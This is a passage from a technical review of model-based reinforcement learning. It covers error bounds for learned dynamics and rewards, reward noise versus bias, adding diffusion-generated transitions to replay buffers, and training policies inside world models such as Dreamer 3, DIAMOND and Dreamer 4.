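The lemma compares probabilities, so it gives no useful bound for a robot whose model is nearly right. If a joint's true angle after one step is 30 degrees and the model predicts 30.01 degrees with certainty, the true and predicted distributions do not overlap. ε_T then reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound does not rule out losing every reward after the first.

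The analysis in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) avoids this by measuring how far apart the real and predicted states are. A 2026 extension of it covers agents that learn the reward as well as the dynamics, meaning the rule that produces the next state. For deterministic dynamics, it gives

|J(π, M) − J(π, M̂)| ≤ ε_rew/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)/[(1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))] × ε_dyn

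where J(π, M) and J(π, M̂) are the returns of the policy π in the real environment and in the model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| ε_rew | largest error in the predicted reward | |
| ε_dyn | largest distance between the predicted and true next state after one step | |
| γ | discount | 0.9 |
| L_r | how sharply the reward can change with the state and action | 1 |
| L_π | how sharply the policy's action can change with the state | 1 |
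| L_f | how sharply the next state can change with the current state and action | 0.5 |

Reward errors don't compound, because the model never uses a predicted reward as an input. Each step adds at most ε_rew to the error, and the discounted total is at most ε_rew/(1−γ), or 10ε_rew in the example.

State errors compound. When the real and predicted states are a distance d apart, the policy's actions in them can differ by up to L_π × d. The next states can then differ by up to L_f(1+L_π)d, plus a new error of up to ε_dyn. In the example, L_f(1+L_π) is 1, so old errors carry over without growing or shrinking, and after t steps the states are at most t × ε_dyn apart. Each unit of distance can change the reward by up to L_r(1+L_π), which is 2 in the example. With discounting, these reward changes add up to at most 180ε_dyn over the whole rollout. An error in the dynamics can therefore lead to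 18 times as much lost return as a reward error of the same size.

If L_f falls from 0.5 to 0.4, each step shrinks earlier errors by a fifth, and the gap between the states never exceeds 5ε_dyn. The coefficient falls from 180 to about 64.

The formula holds only if γL_f(1+L_π) is below 1, which means discounting has to shrink future rewards faster than errors grow. In the example, the product is 0.9. Raising L_f to 0.55 multiplies the dynamics coefficient by ten, to 1,800, and at 0.56 the formula no longer applies.

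Many real systems fail this condition. Two parked cars a metre apart will still be a metre apart a moment later, so L_f is at least 1 for anything that can stand still in different places. With a discount of 0.99, L_π would then have to be below about 0.01, so the policy could hardly react to its surroundings.

The difficulty arises partly because the formula assumes that every reaction of the policy makes an error worse. A policy can also correct errors, as a driver does by steering back after drifting towards the kerb. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an earlier bound with a very similar dynamics term, but it uses a single constant for the policy and the model together. A policy that brings nearby states closer together can lower that constant.

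The same proof works with the learned model's constants in place of the environment's. Developers can train a model to have a smoother internal representation of the environment, even though they can't make the environment itself smoother. This is one reason to use temporal straightening, a training objective that makes a model's successive predicted states follow a nearly straight path.

### What a bound can tell a practitioner

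Numerical tests of the formula covered 525 combinations of an environment, a policy and a deliberately altered model. The bound held in all of them. In the tightest case, the true difference in return was 99.95 per cent of the bound, but the difference was usually far smaller. At the median, the bound was about 29 times the true difference on 375 control problems with linear dynamics and about 286 times on 150 synthetic environments.

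An error bound of 100 on a policy's return, when the typical error is nearer 1, is too loose to help a practitioner decide whether the policy is safe to deploy or how long a rollout should be. Most practitioners couldn't calculate the bound either, because L_f, L_r and the two errors are maxima over every possible state and action, including those absent from the training data.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, ran into this problem with a working agent. They trained teams of agents inside a world model while limiting a safety cost, such as units lost in a StarCraft battle or time spent over a speed limit. They wanted a margin such that a policy that met the limit by that much in the model would also meet it in reality. For 14-step rollouts and a discount of 0.99, theory gave

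13.1ε_c + 83.2c_max ε_P

where ε_c is the error in the predicted cost, c_max the largest cost per step, and ε_P the error in the transition probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once ε_P passes 0.16, the margin is larger than any gap a model could produce. The best limit on ε_P that they could derive from their training data was above 1.

In a direct comparison of real and imagined cost across 18 training runs, the model predicted too little cost in 17, and the other run had almost no real cost. The shortfall was 33 per cent of the real cost on a StarCraft task and 35 per cent on a simulated running robot. On the StarCraft task, the cost predictor's bias was under 1 per cent of the real cost, so most of the error came from elsewhere. The bias in predicting where the agents would go next had the same sign as the overall error.

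Shmueli and Shperberg also derived an exact formula for the gap, which helps explain why bounds are so loose. Errors of opposite sign cancel out in the actual gap, but a bound adds up their sizes.

The policy still trained on imagined cost, but the penalty for cost was set from real episodes. On the StarCraft task, the average cost was 2.05, compared with 2.49 when the penalty was set from imagined cost, and the win rate was 95 per cent either way. With three runs each and a spread of about 0.4, chance could explain the difference in cost. The measured gap between imagined and real cost is better evidence for using real episodes, because a penalty based on imagined cost would have been too lenient in nearly every run.

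A bound's numbers are unreliable, but it can still help a practitioner choose what to change. In the Lipschitz formula, a smoother policy, a smoother model and a shorter horizon all reduce the return lost to dynamics errors, but only a shorter horizon reduces the return lost to reward errors.

### Dividing a data budget

The formula also gives a rule for dividing a data budget between transition samples, which teach the model what happens next, and reward samples, which teach it how good each outcome is. In a video game, every transition comes with a score, so the budget doesn't need to be divided. Reward samples can cost more than transition samples when people have to label them, for example by judging whether a robot has folded a towel properly.

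The rule assumes that each error falls as a power of the number of samples: ε_dyn is proportional to N_dyn^−α and ε_rew to N_rew^−β. The bound is then smallest when

(spending on transitions)/(spending on rewards) = (α/β) × (dynamics part of the bound)/(reward part of the bound)

More money should go to the error that contributes more to the bound, and to the error that falls faster with extra data.

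To estimate α and β, researchers built an artificial environment from fixed, random neural networks, with 12 state variables and 4 action variables. They trained models on between 2,000 and 200,000 samples, with 100 runs at each size. The exponents were 0.11 for the dynamics and 0.96 for the reward, so ten times as much data cut the reward error by 89 per cent but the dynamics error by only 22 per cent. This may be because the reward is a single number, while the next state has 12. The difference is not general, since both exponents were close to 1 in a separate set of 30 linear control problems.

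With these error curves, the constants from the worked example, equal prices and a budget of 100,000 samples, the rule recommends about 92,300 transitions and 7,700 rewards. This lowers the bound by only about 6 per cent compared with an even split, because the dynamics error dominates the total and hardly responds to more data. (The curves describe average squared errors, which here stand in for the worst-case errors in the bound.)

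With the worst-case constants, the rule overstated the best ratio of transitions to rewards on all 30 linear control problems, by a factor of about 2,000 at the median. Measured sensitivities, which record how much the return changes after a slight change to the model, can replace those constants. With them, the rule was typically within about 6 per cent of the right ratio on 18 problems with curved value functions. Measuring the sensitivities means recalculating the return under altered models, which may be impractical for a large system. Without them, the rule can only indicate which way to shift money. For example, a shorter horizon or a smoother model is a reason to shift it towards rewards.

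### Noisy rewards and biased rewards

More data corrects random reward errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a shopping agent can buy either an item that matches the request perfectly, worth 1, or one in the wrong colour, worth 0.75. One grader gives scores that are right on average but vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the two items' average scores is uncertain by about 0.07 after 100 purchases of each and by about 0.007 after 10,000, so the agent learns which item is better. A second grader is consistent but adds 0.3 to the score of any listing with a long description. If only the wrong-colour item has a long description, it always scores 1.05 while the perfect match scores 1, so the agent learns to buy the wrong colour no matter how many purchases it makes.

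The mathematics for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, bears this out. In place of an advantage estimate, REINFORCE uses the discounted rewards that followed each action, and it averages the gradient over K rollouts. If the reward noise has a mean of zero and is independent from step to step, the average gradient is still correct. The noise increases its variance by at most

σ²HW²/(K(1−γ)²)

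where σ² is the variance of the noise, H the number of steps in a rollout, and W² the average, over rollouts, of the largest squared gradient of an action's log-probability. Doubling the number of rollouts halves this term.

A reward with a systematic bias b(s, a) leads the agent to optimise a different goal, the true return plus B, where B is the expected discounted sum of the biases along a rollout. The expected squared error of the gradient becomes

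(variance of one rollout's gradient)/K + ‖∇B‖²

More rollouts shrink only the first term. A bias is harmless only if the policy can't affect its total, so that ∇B is zero. Adding 0.1 to every step's reward is harmless when all rollouts have the same length, but if the agent can end a rollout early, it rewards the agent for prolonging the rollout.

The good news about noise applies less to trained reward networks, which normally give the same state and action the same score every time. A wrong score is repeated on every visit, so it biases the agent's reward even if the error began as random noise in the labels. Independent noise is more likely when a new human or a randomised grader scores each rollout. A language model that judges an agent's work can be both inconsistent and biased.

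For noise alone, there is a simple way to choose between a few careful labels and many cheap ones. If labelling one rollout costs c and leaves a noise variance of σ²(c), a fixed budget buys a number of rollouts proportional to 1/c, so the best price is the one that minimises c × σ²(c). Three cases give different answers:

- If doubling the price more than halves the variance, the most careful labels are the best buy.
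- If doubling the price exactly halves the variance, as when a developer averages the scores of independent graders, the noise term is the same at any price. Cheap labels then have a slight advantage, because the additional rollouts also reduce the ordinary variance of the gradient.
- If some noise remains at any price, for instance because graders disagree about what counts as a good fold, and the rest falls in proportion to the money spent, the cheapest labels win.

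The calculation doesn't work for a cheap grader with a systematic fault, because the extra rollouts leave ‖∇B‖² unchanged.

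## Adding generated transitions to the replay buffer

A generator trained on the transitions in a replay buffer can produce similar ones. Because it generates each transition whole instead of simulating the environment step by step, it can avoid compounding error. An off-policy agent then trains on both the real and the generated transitions.

Researchers tried adding generated transitions to the replay buffer for several years before it worked well. *Bootstrapping a DQN Replay Memory with Synthetic Experiences* (2020) built new transitions from stored real ones in environments with discrete states. Others trained older kinds of generative network, which could not match real data even on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task. *Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2023) instead used a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Most later work builds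 on its method, SynthER.

### How a diffusion model writes a transition

For the simulated robot Walker2d, a transition is a row of 42 numbers: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and a flag for whether the attempt ended. Training takes a real row x, rescaled so that each number typically lies near 0, and adds random noise ε with standard deviation σ. A network D learns to recover the original row by minimising

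‖D(x + ε; σ) − x‖²

averaged over many rows and noise levels. When the noise is slight, only a few real rows resemble the corrupted one, and the network can nearly recover the original. When the noise is heavy, many rows could have produced the result, and the network's best answer is their average.

Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise. Each step moves the row slightly towards the network's estimate of a clean one and lowers the noise level. SynthER takes 128 steps. Each step adjusts all 42 numbers together, so the next state is consistent with the state and action if the network has learned how they are related.

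An agent's performance depends heavily on the quality of the generator. Lu and colleagues trained agents only on generated copies of a dataset from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, agents trained on the diffusion model's data scored 45.9, about the same as with the real data. Data from two older types of generative network led to scores of 27.1 and 24.3.

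### SynthER with and without new real data

In online learning, SynthER retrains its diffusion model on the replay buffer every 10,000 real steps and then generates a million transitions. Half of each training batch is real and half is generated. The agent is ordinary SAC, except that it makes 20 updates per real step instead of one.

SAC usually gets worse with that many updates because its critic overfits the few real transitions it has. REDQ, an algorithm designed for frequent updates, prevents this with an ensemble of ten critics. SynthER doesn't use the ensemble, yet it matched or beat REDQ on most of six tasks from Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both learned from far fewer real steps than SAC with one update per step, but they needed more computation. A run of 200,000 steps took about 21 hours with SynthER, 23 with REDQ and 2 with SAC.

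For offline reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues replaced each dataset in D4RL, a standard benchmark, with 5 million generated transitions. Agents trained only on the generated data did as well as agents trained on the real data. *FaST* (Campa, Das and Das, 2026) repeated the comparison with a million generated transitions and two learning algorithms. The average score over nine datasets of walking and running robots was 75.3 with real data and 74.9 with SynthER's data. This is a good result for the generator, but the agents did not improve. Most of these datasets already held a million transitions or more.

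The gains appeared when real data were scarce. Lu and colleagues cut three Walker2d datasets down to between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions and used SynthER to expand them to 5 million. On one dataset, 3 per cent of the data, or about 60,000 transitions, was enough to nearly match the full dataset's score.

Simple data augmentation did much worse than SynthER on the reduced datasets. Lu and colleagues tried adding random noise to the states, multiplying the states by a random factor, and scaling the change from one state to the next. They then replayed transitions from SynthER and from the best of these methods, added noise, in the simulator to check their accuracy. SynthER's transitions were farther from the real data than the noisy ones but matched the simulator much better. Random noise in a robot's knee angle may put its foot through the floor, whereas SynthER's diffusion model has learned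 which postures occur.

### Generating the most useful transitions

SynthER generates each kind of transition in proportion to how often it appears in the buffer. If a robot is lying on the floor in 95 per cent of the real transitions, it will be on the floor in about 95 per cent of the generated ones. *Prioritized Generative Replay* (PGR; Wang, Frans and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by giving the diffusion model a relevance score as an extra input. PGR then generates transitions using scores like those of the highest-scoring real ones.

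The score that worked best was curiosity. A small network g predicts the features h(s′) of the next state from those of the current state and the action, and the score is its error:

½‖g(h(s), a) − h(s′)‖²

A high score marks a transition of a kind the agent has rarely met. Wang and colleagues report these average returns after 100,000 real steps (300,000 for finger-turn-hard, where rewards are rare):

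| Task | SAC | REDQ | SynthER | PGR with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped-walk | 178 | 497 | 727 | 928 |
| Cheetah-run | 347 | 607 | 729 | 817 |
| Reacher-hard | 654 | 734 | 839 | 915 |
| Finger-turn-hard | 591 | 521 | 554 | 886 |
| Walker2d | 880 | 3,819 | 4,829 | 5,682 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,065 | 6,331 | 8,165 | 9,235 |
| Hopper | 2,033 | 3,276 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

Requesting transitions with high rewards did worse than using no score. On quadruped-walk, the return was 510, compared with 727 for SynthER. Wang and colleagues explain that such transitions show the agent what a good situation looks like but not how to reach one.

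They also tried prioritized experience replay, an older method that replays the most relevant real transitions more often. It did worse than generating new transitions when both methods used the same scores.

### Steering trajectories towards the current policy

Another weakness of SynthER is that its data reflect the policies that filled the buffer, while the agent needs to know what follows from its own current choices. Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, generate trajectories of 16 steps in a single pass. At each denoising step, they push every action slightly in the direction that makes it more probable under the current policy. The diffusion model then adjusts the rest of the trajectory to fit. The result approximates sampling trajectories τ with probability proportional to

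p(τ) × ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ)^λ

where p is the distribution of the recorded data, π is the current policy, and λ sets the strength of the push.

Suppose customers in recorded shopping trips clicked the first sneaker 90 per cent of the time and opened a comparison 10 per cent of the time, while the current policy would click the sneaker 20 per cent of the time and open a comparison 80 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so 31 per cent of generated trips include the comparison. With λ = 2, the weights are 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, and the share rises to 64 per cent. If no customer ever opened a comparison, the share is zero for any λ. Sampling exactly from the current policy would also require dividing by the old policy's probabilities, which are usually unknown. Leaving them out keeps the generated trips close to the data.

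On nine D4RL datasets from walking and running robots, the algorithm TD3+BC scored an average of 44.5 when trained on real data, 41.1 on unguided trajectories and 49.5 on guided ones. Another algorithm, IQL, hardly benefited (46.9, 47.0 and 47.9). The generated trajectories were also more accurate than those of a model that predicts one step at a time, especially for policies very different from the one that collected the data.

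Other methods generate whole trajectories for online learning. *ATraDiff* (2024) generates trajectories from the agent's current state and adds them to the replay buffer. *World Models via Policy-Guided Trajectory Diffusion* (2023) generates trajectories under the current policy, so that on-policy algorithms can use them.

### What generated data can add

A generator trained only on the replay buffer gets all its information about the environment from it. If two environments would have filled the buffer with the same transitions, the generator would produce the same data for both, and that data could not help an agent tell them apart.

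The generator adds an assumption, roughly that the environment behaves smoothly between recorded examples. This is often reasonable for a knee angle but can be wrong in the shop. With a price limit of 90 dollars, an otherwise perfect pair of sneakers earns a reward of 1 at 85 dollars and 0.75 at 95. A generator might produce a purchase at 91 dollars with a reward of 0.9, which the real shop would never give.

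In online training, generated data can also lead to new information indirectly, because a policy that improves sooner reaches new states sooner and collects different real data. Wang and colleagues found that PGR's agent moved towards less familiar real states during training than SynthER's agent did. To test whether exploration explained all of PGR's advantage, they gave REDQ a reward for visiting unfamiliar states. This raised REDQ's return on quadruped-walk from 497 to 687, but PGR still reached 928.

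### Where the gain comes from

One explanation is that the generated data smooths the critic's estimates by filling the gaps between real transitions. The offline results fit this well. SynthER helped on small datasets, which have large gaps, but hardly at all on large ones. On one dataset, its benefit levelled off at about 5 million generated transitions. Adding noise worked poorly, which suggests that the generated transitions must also obey the environment's physics.

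More accurate generated transitions do not always help an agent learn more, however. When Wang and colleagues replayed transitions in the simulator, PGR's were no more accurate than SynthER's, yet agents trained with PGR performed better. *RIFT* (2026), which generates transitions to transfer data between environments, also found that next-step accuracy did not predict how much the agent improved.

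A related explanation is that the generated data act as regularisation, keeping the networks from memorising the real data. A rough calculation shows why the networks might need this. With 256 transitions per batch, SynthER's agent makes 25.6 million draws from its real buffer in the 10,000 steps after the first retraining. The buffer then holds only 10,000 to 20,000 transitions, so the agent uses each of the early ones about 1,800 times, compared with about 26 times for each of the million generated ones. Wang and colleagues measured the share of inactive neurons in the policy network, a common sign of overfitting. On quadruped-walk, this share was high and rising for REDQ, lower for SynthER and lowest for PGR.

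But variety alone is not enough on hard tasks, as SynthER's failures in the MAD-TD experiments showed. In the same paper, Voelcker and colleagues searched for the small changes to an action that most altered the critic's estimate. On the humanoid tasks, these changes had a larger effect on critics trained without MAD-TD's predictions for the current policy's actions. This also supports smoothing, but suggests it has to happen around the actions the policy is about to take.

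Lu and colleagues also proposed that generated data make larger networks safe to train. They tested this by training TD3+BC using networks with about six times as many weights. The larger networks' average score on the robot datasets was 59.5 with real data and 65.9 with generated data, compared with 59.0 for the original small networks on real data. The benefit is not general, since IQL and a third algorithm, EDAC, gained nothing from larger networks. The evidence is weaker for online training, where Wang and colleagues found on quadruped-walk that larger networks improved REDQ, which uses only real data, about as much as they improved SynthER and PGR.

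The remaining explanation is selection, which the 2026 work supports most directly. Campa and colleagues split the generator into separate models that produce the state, then the action, then the next state, the reward and the end flag, so they can redraw an action while keeping the state. For each state, their method FaST draws ten actions and keeps the one that a critic rates highest. With data from mediocre policies, agents trained on the generated data beat agents trained on the real data in 11 of 12 settings, by 8.9 points on average. The critic had learned from the same dataset, so the improvement came from better use of the existing data. FaST also generates a million transitions in 19 seconds, compared with 29 minutes for SynthER.

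### When generated data hurts

Selecting generated transitions with a critic fails when the critic is wrong. On datasets that mix a mediocre policy with an expert one, agents trained on FaST's selected data sometimes scored far lower than agents trained on real data: 66 versus 89 on HalfCheetah with TD3+BC, and 44 versus 80 on Hopper with IQL. A different method, which discards the 80 per cent of generated transitions that the same critic rates lowest, failed on the same datasets. Campa and colleagues suspect that a critic trained on data from both policies sometimes rates the mediocre policy's actions above the expert's.

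Using too large a share of generated data can also harm training. When Wang and colleagues raised the share in each batch from 50 to 75 per cent, PGR still performed well, SynthER less so. At 87.5 per cent the performance of both collapsed. The test used deliberately weakened diffusion models, so 87.5 per cent is not a general limit. The offline agents had learned from generated data alone, but their generators had usually trained on far more real transitions than an online agent has early in training.

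de Freitas, Ziakas and Russo (2026), in *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models*, found harm even at modest accuracy demands, since their model had to predict only one step per stored transition. They trained simulated robot arms from camera images on three tasks. An offline policy succeeded 48.2 per cent of the time on average. Further training on generated transitions that used the policy's own unimproved actions lowered this to 42.2 per cent. When a critic improved and chose the actions, success rose to 51.6 per cent.

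Most of that gain did not depend on the world model. On the task of moving a single cube, choosing actions with the critic alone gave a success rate of 89.3 per cent, and adding the model's predictions gave 90.9, a difference well within the variation between runs. In these experiments the critic had learned only from real data. When de Freitas and colleagues also trained the critic on generated transitions, success fell to 30.7 per cent, with a very wide spread between runs. That test changed the rewards, the next states and the way the policy learned all at once, so it is unclear which change caused the fall.

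## Training a policy entirely inside a world model

MBPO and SynthER mix generated transitions with real ones when they train an agent online. A more radical design trains the policy only on generated experience. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026), which derived the Lipschitz bound for learned rewards and dynamics, describes a setup in which a learned dynamics model generates the rollouts, a learned reward model scores them, and the policy is updated without real interaction. The agent may still act in the real environment between updates to collect data for the world model. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy inside a neural world model in 2018, and it learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

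### Latent imagination

A 64-by-64 colour frame from a video game holds 12,288 numbers, and few of them affect what the player should do next. Latent imagination therefore works with a latent state, a set of numbers into which a network compresses what the agent has seen so far. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays in the real environment and stores what happens in a replay buffer.
2. The world model trains on stored sequences. It learns to compress each frame into a latent state and to predict the next latent state and the reward from the current latent state and an action.
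3. Starting from the latent state of a stored moment, the policy chooses an action and the model predicts the next latent state and reward. The two alternate for a fixed number of steps.
4. The algorithm updates the policy from the returns of these imagined rollouts.

The model doesn't have to draw any frames in step 3, which makes imagined steps cheap.

### The parts of Dreamer 3

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the third version of an agent that trains its policy inside a world model. *Nature* published the work in 2025. The agent's world model has six parts, and its latent state consists of a memory h, which summarises the past, and a code z, which describes the current frame.

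| Part | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | previous memory, code and action | new memory h |
| Encoder | h and the current observation | code z |
| Dynamics predictor | h only | a guess at z |
| Reward predictor | h and z | the reward |
| Continue predictor | h and z | whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | h and z | a reconstruction of the observation |

There are no observations to encode in an imagined rollout, so the dynamics predictor's guess takes the place of the encoder's code.

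The world model trains on the sum

L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The first term is large when the model reconstructs the observation badly or mispredicts the reward or the end of the episode. The other two both measure the gap between the encoder's code and the predictor's output. L_dyn adjusts the predictor to match the encoder, while L_rep adjusts the encoder so that its codes are easier to predict. The weight on L_rep is small because an encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by giving every frame the same one, but those codes would carry no information about the frames. For the same reason, Hafner and colleagues switch both terms off whenever the gap is below a small threshold.

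Dreamer 3's decoder isn't used in imagined rollouts, but it matters a great deal in training. In a test on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping the latent states. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction error, which can be computed without rewards.

### How the actor and critic learn

The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return from each latent state. Imagined rollouts last only 15 steps, while the discount of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. The critic has to account for everything after the rollout ends. Working backwards from the last imagined state, where the return is simply the critic's estimate, the algorithm computes

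Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, c is the model's prediction of whether the episode continues, v is the critic's estimate and λ is 0.95. If the reward is 1, the critic's estimate is 4 and the return computed from later in the rollout is 5, the return is 1 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 5), or about 5.94.

The actor's update is the policy gradient with the advantage (Rₜ − vₜ)/max(1, S), plus a small bonus for varied actions. S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Dividing by S keeps large returns from overwhelming the bonus, and keeping the divisor at 1 or above avoids magnifying noise when rewards are rare.

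Dreamer 3 never simulates a whole game. Like MBPO, it runs short rollouts from states that the agent really reached. Each rollout lasts 15 steps, or three quarters of a second in Minecraft, which runs at 20 steps a second. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, those 15 steps cover only about 4 per cent of the discounted return, and the critic estimates the rest. On Minecraft, Dreamer 3 replays 32 stored steps for every new one. If each replayed step starts a rollout, that makes 480 imagined steps per real step, compared with MBPO's 400.

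The actor learns only from imagined experience, but the critic also trains on real sequences from the replay buffer, with a weight of 0.3. This helps where the model predicts rewards poorly.

### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually need retuning for each new kind of task, partly because rewards and observations vary so much in size. MBPO failed on humanoid-stand when large state variables drowned out a small reward. Dreamer 3 compresses such quantities with the function

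symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 10,000 into 9.2. To predict rewards and returns, the networks assign probabilities to a fixed set of values spaced exponentially far apart, so a huge target does not cause a huge update.

With these techniques, Hafner and colleagues ran Dreamer 3 on more than 150 tasks in eight benchmarks. It beat PPO on all eight and beat or matched most of the specialised algorithms. On DMLab, a set of 3D mazes and puzzles, it did better after 100 million frames than two strong model-free agents did after a billion. On Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game, EfficientZero still scored highest, using tree search and several other additions.

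Dreamer 3's "one configuration" kept the same learning rates, loss weights and rollout length, but the number of replayed steps per real step ranged from 32 to 1,024, and the networks had 12 million or 200 million weights depending on the benchmark. More replay and larger networks both reduced the number of real steps Dreamer 3 needed, so a developer can use more computation to make up for fewer real steps.

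### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to obtain 11 other items first, from a log to an iron pickaxe. Each game takes place in a new random world, and an experienced human needs about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for each of the 12 items, once per episode, and small rewards and penalties for gaining and losing health.

Ten Dreamer 3 agents each trained for 100 million real steps, about 1,400 hours of Minecraft play. All ten found at least one diamond during training, without human demonstrations. None of the agents trained with three model-free methods found any. At the end of training, Dreamer 3 got a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of episodes, and its average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the best alternative. Each run took about nine days on one graphics processor.

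The game was somewhat easier than the version people play. Breaking blocks took less sustained effort, crafting an item was a single action, and the agent received an exact count of its inventory. The experiment also can't show how many real steps the world model saved in reaching a diamond, because no model-free agent found one.

### DIAMOND and small visual details

A compressed state can lose important details, such as a traffic light in the distance. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) tested whether such losses matter with DIAMOND, an agent whose world model is a diffusion model that generates the next frame directly. The model takes the last few frames and actions, a separate network predicts the reward, and the policy learns from the generated frames.

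The table compares DIAMOND with Dreamer 3, IRIS and STORM on Atari 100k, which consists of 26 games with 100,000 actions each. IRIS and STORM compress frames into discrete codes and predict the codes with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A human-normalised score of 0 means random play and 1 means human level.

| | IRIS | Dreamer 3 | STORM | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
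| Asterix | 854 | 932 | 1,028 | 3,699 |
| Breakout | 84 | 31 | 16 | 133 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 15,565 | 17,564 | 20,673 |
| Bank Heist | 53 | 649 | 641 | 20 |
| Frostbite | 259 | 909 | 1,316 | 274 |
| Mean human-normalised score | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| Mean of the middle half of scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

DIAMOND had the highest mean score so far of any agent trained entirely inside a world model. But three games (Boxing, Krull and Breakout) account for nearly half of that mean, and DIAMOND only ties with STORM on the last row, which excludes extreme scores.

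The case for visual detail is stronger in some games. Alonso and colleagues trained the world models of DIAMOND and IRIS on the same 100,000 frames of expert play and compared their output. In Asterix, IRIS's model generated an enemy that turned into a reward, back into an enemy and then into a reward again, which would make it hard for an agent to learn to avoid enemies. DIAMOND's frames were consistent, and its policy scored four times as high as IRIS's. The two agents learn in a similar way, so the world model probably explains much of the gap, but a direct test would change only the model's visual detail.

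Alonso and colleagues also trained a larger version on 87 hours of recorded play from the shooting game *Counter-Strike*. People could play inside it for hundreds of steps, but it let them jump again in mid-air, which players in the recordings rarely tried. When a player walked up to a wall, the model could generate a new weapon or a different part of the map instead of preserving the scene. This example illustrates a distinction made in the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) between whether successive frames fit together and whether the world behind them stays the same.

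### Why denoising makes rollouts slow

A diffusion model turns noise into a frame over several passes through its network, and fewer passes mean lower quality. With a single pass, DIAMOND's model produced the average of all the frames that might come next. This worked in Breakout, where the next frame is predictable, but in Boxing the model drew the computer-controlled opponent as a blur, so Alonso and colleagues settled on three passes.

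The passes also have to happen in order, because the policy needs a finished frame to choose an action and the model needs that action to generate the next frame. At three passes per frame, a 15-step rollout takes 45 sequential passes. One DIAMOND run on Atari 100k took 2.9 days, compared with about 0.1 days for Dreamer 3, though the two ran on different graphics processors.

Cohen, Nabati and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon Imagination*, reduced the cost by denoising many future frames at once, with the nearer frames further along. Their schedule has two settings: B, the total number of passes for the rollout, and ν, which controls how many frames are partly denoised at the same time. After pass b, the clean fraction of frame t (counting from 0) in a rollout of h frames is

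−t/ν + (b/B) × (1 + (h − 1)/ν)

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. For 32 frames, with ν = 4 and B = 16, the first three frames are 55, 30 and 5 per cent clean after one pass. After two passes, the first frame is finished and the next four are 84, 59, 34 and 9 per cent clean. Each pass advances the front by about two frames, so 16 passes complete all 32. Generating frames one at a time takes at least 32.

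The policy must now choose actions from frames that are still noisy, and revise those actions as the frames become clearer. Each revision changes the frames that follow, which can prompt more revisions. Suppose the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.6 on one pass and 0.65 on the next. If the algorithm samples again on each pass, the action changes 47 per cent of the time, almost entirely through chance. Cohen and colleagues instead draw one random number between 0 and 1 for that action and keep it. The action is "up" whenever the number is below the current probability of "up", so it changes only if the number lies between 0.6 and 0.65, which happens 5 per cent of the time. With more than two actions, the method makes a similar comparison for each in turn, in a random order that it also keeps fixed.

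Cohen and colleagues tested Horizon Imagination on four Atari games and four 3D games, with five runs each. The 16-pass version performed as well as the version that generated one frame at a time in 32 passes. When they went back to sampling afresh, performance fell substantially and collapsed on two of the Atari games. Halving the passes cut training time on Atari only from about 27 hours to 19, because the world model still had to be trained. Horizon Imagination works only with a fixed list of actions, such as the buttons of a game controller. Cohen and colleagues tried only ν = 4 when training agents.

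### Dreamer 4

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, took on a harder version of the Minecraft task. Dreamer 4 has to learn from recordings alone, look at ordinary video instead of an inventory list, and craft items by moving a mouse. Its world model is a diffusion transformer with about 2 billion weights. Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns to compress and predict video, given the player's actions.
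2. The same network learns to imitate the recorded players on 20 smaller tasks, such as mining a log, and to predict when a task is complete.
3. The policy practises in rollouts that the world model generates from recorded starting points. The world model itself stays fixed.

In the second phase, half the video comes from moments when players completed a task. The world model is not trained to make predictions on these clips, because it might learn to predict success whatever the agent does. It also does not receive the current task as input, so the task can affect its predictions only through the agent's actions.

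In the third phase, the update raises the probability of every imagined action with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, regardless of the advantage's size. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the imitator from the second phase. This limits how far the policy can drift into situations that the recordings don't cover.

#### Four passes per frame

The network must generate 20 frames a second to match the speed of the game. Hafner and colleagues trained it to take large denoising steps by teaching it to end each one where two half-sized steps would. The table gives the speed on one graphics processor and a score for how much the generated video differs from real video, where lower is better.

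| Version of the world model | Frames per second | Distance from real video |
|---|---|---|
| 64 passes per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 passes per frame | 9.1 | 875 |
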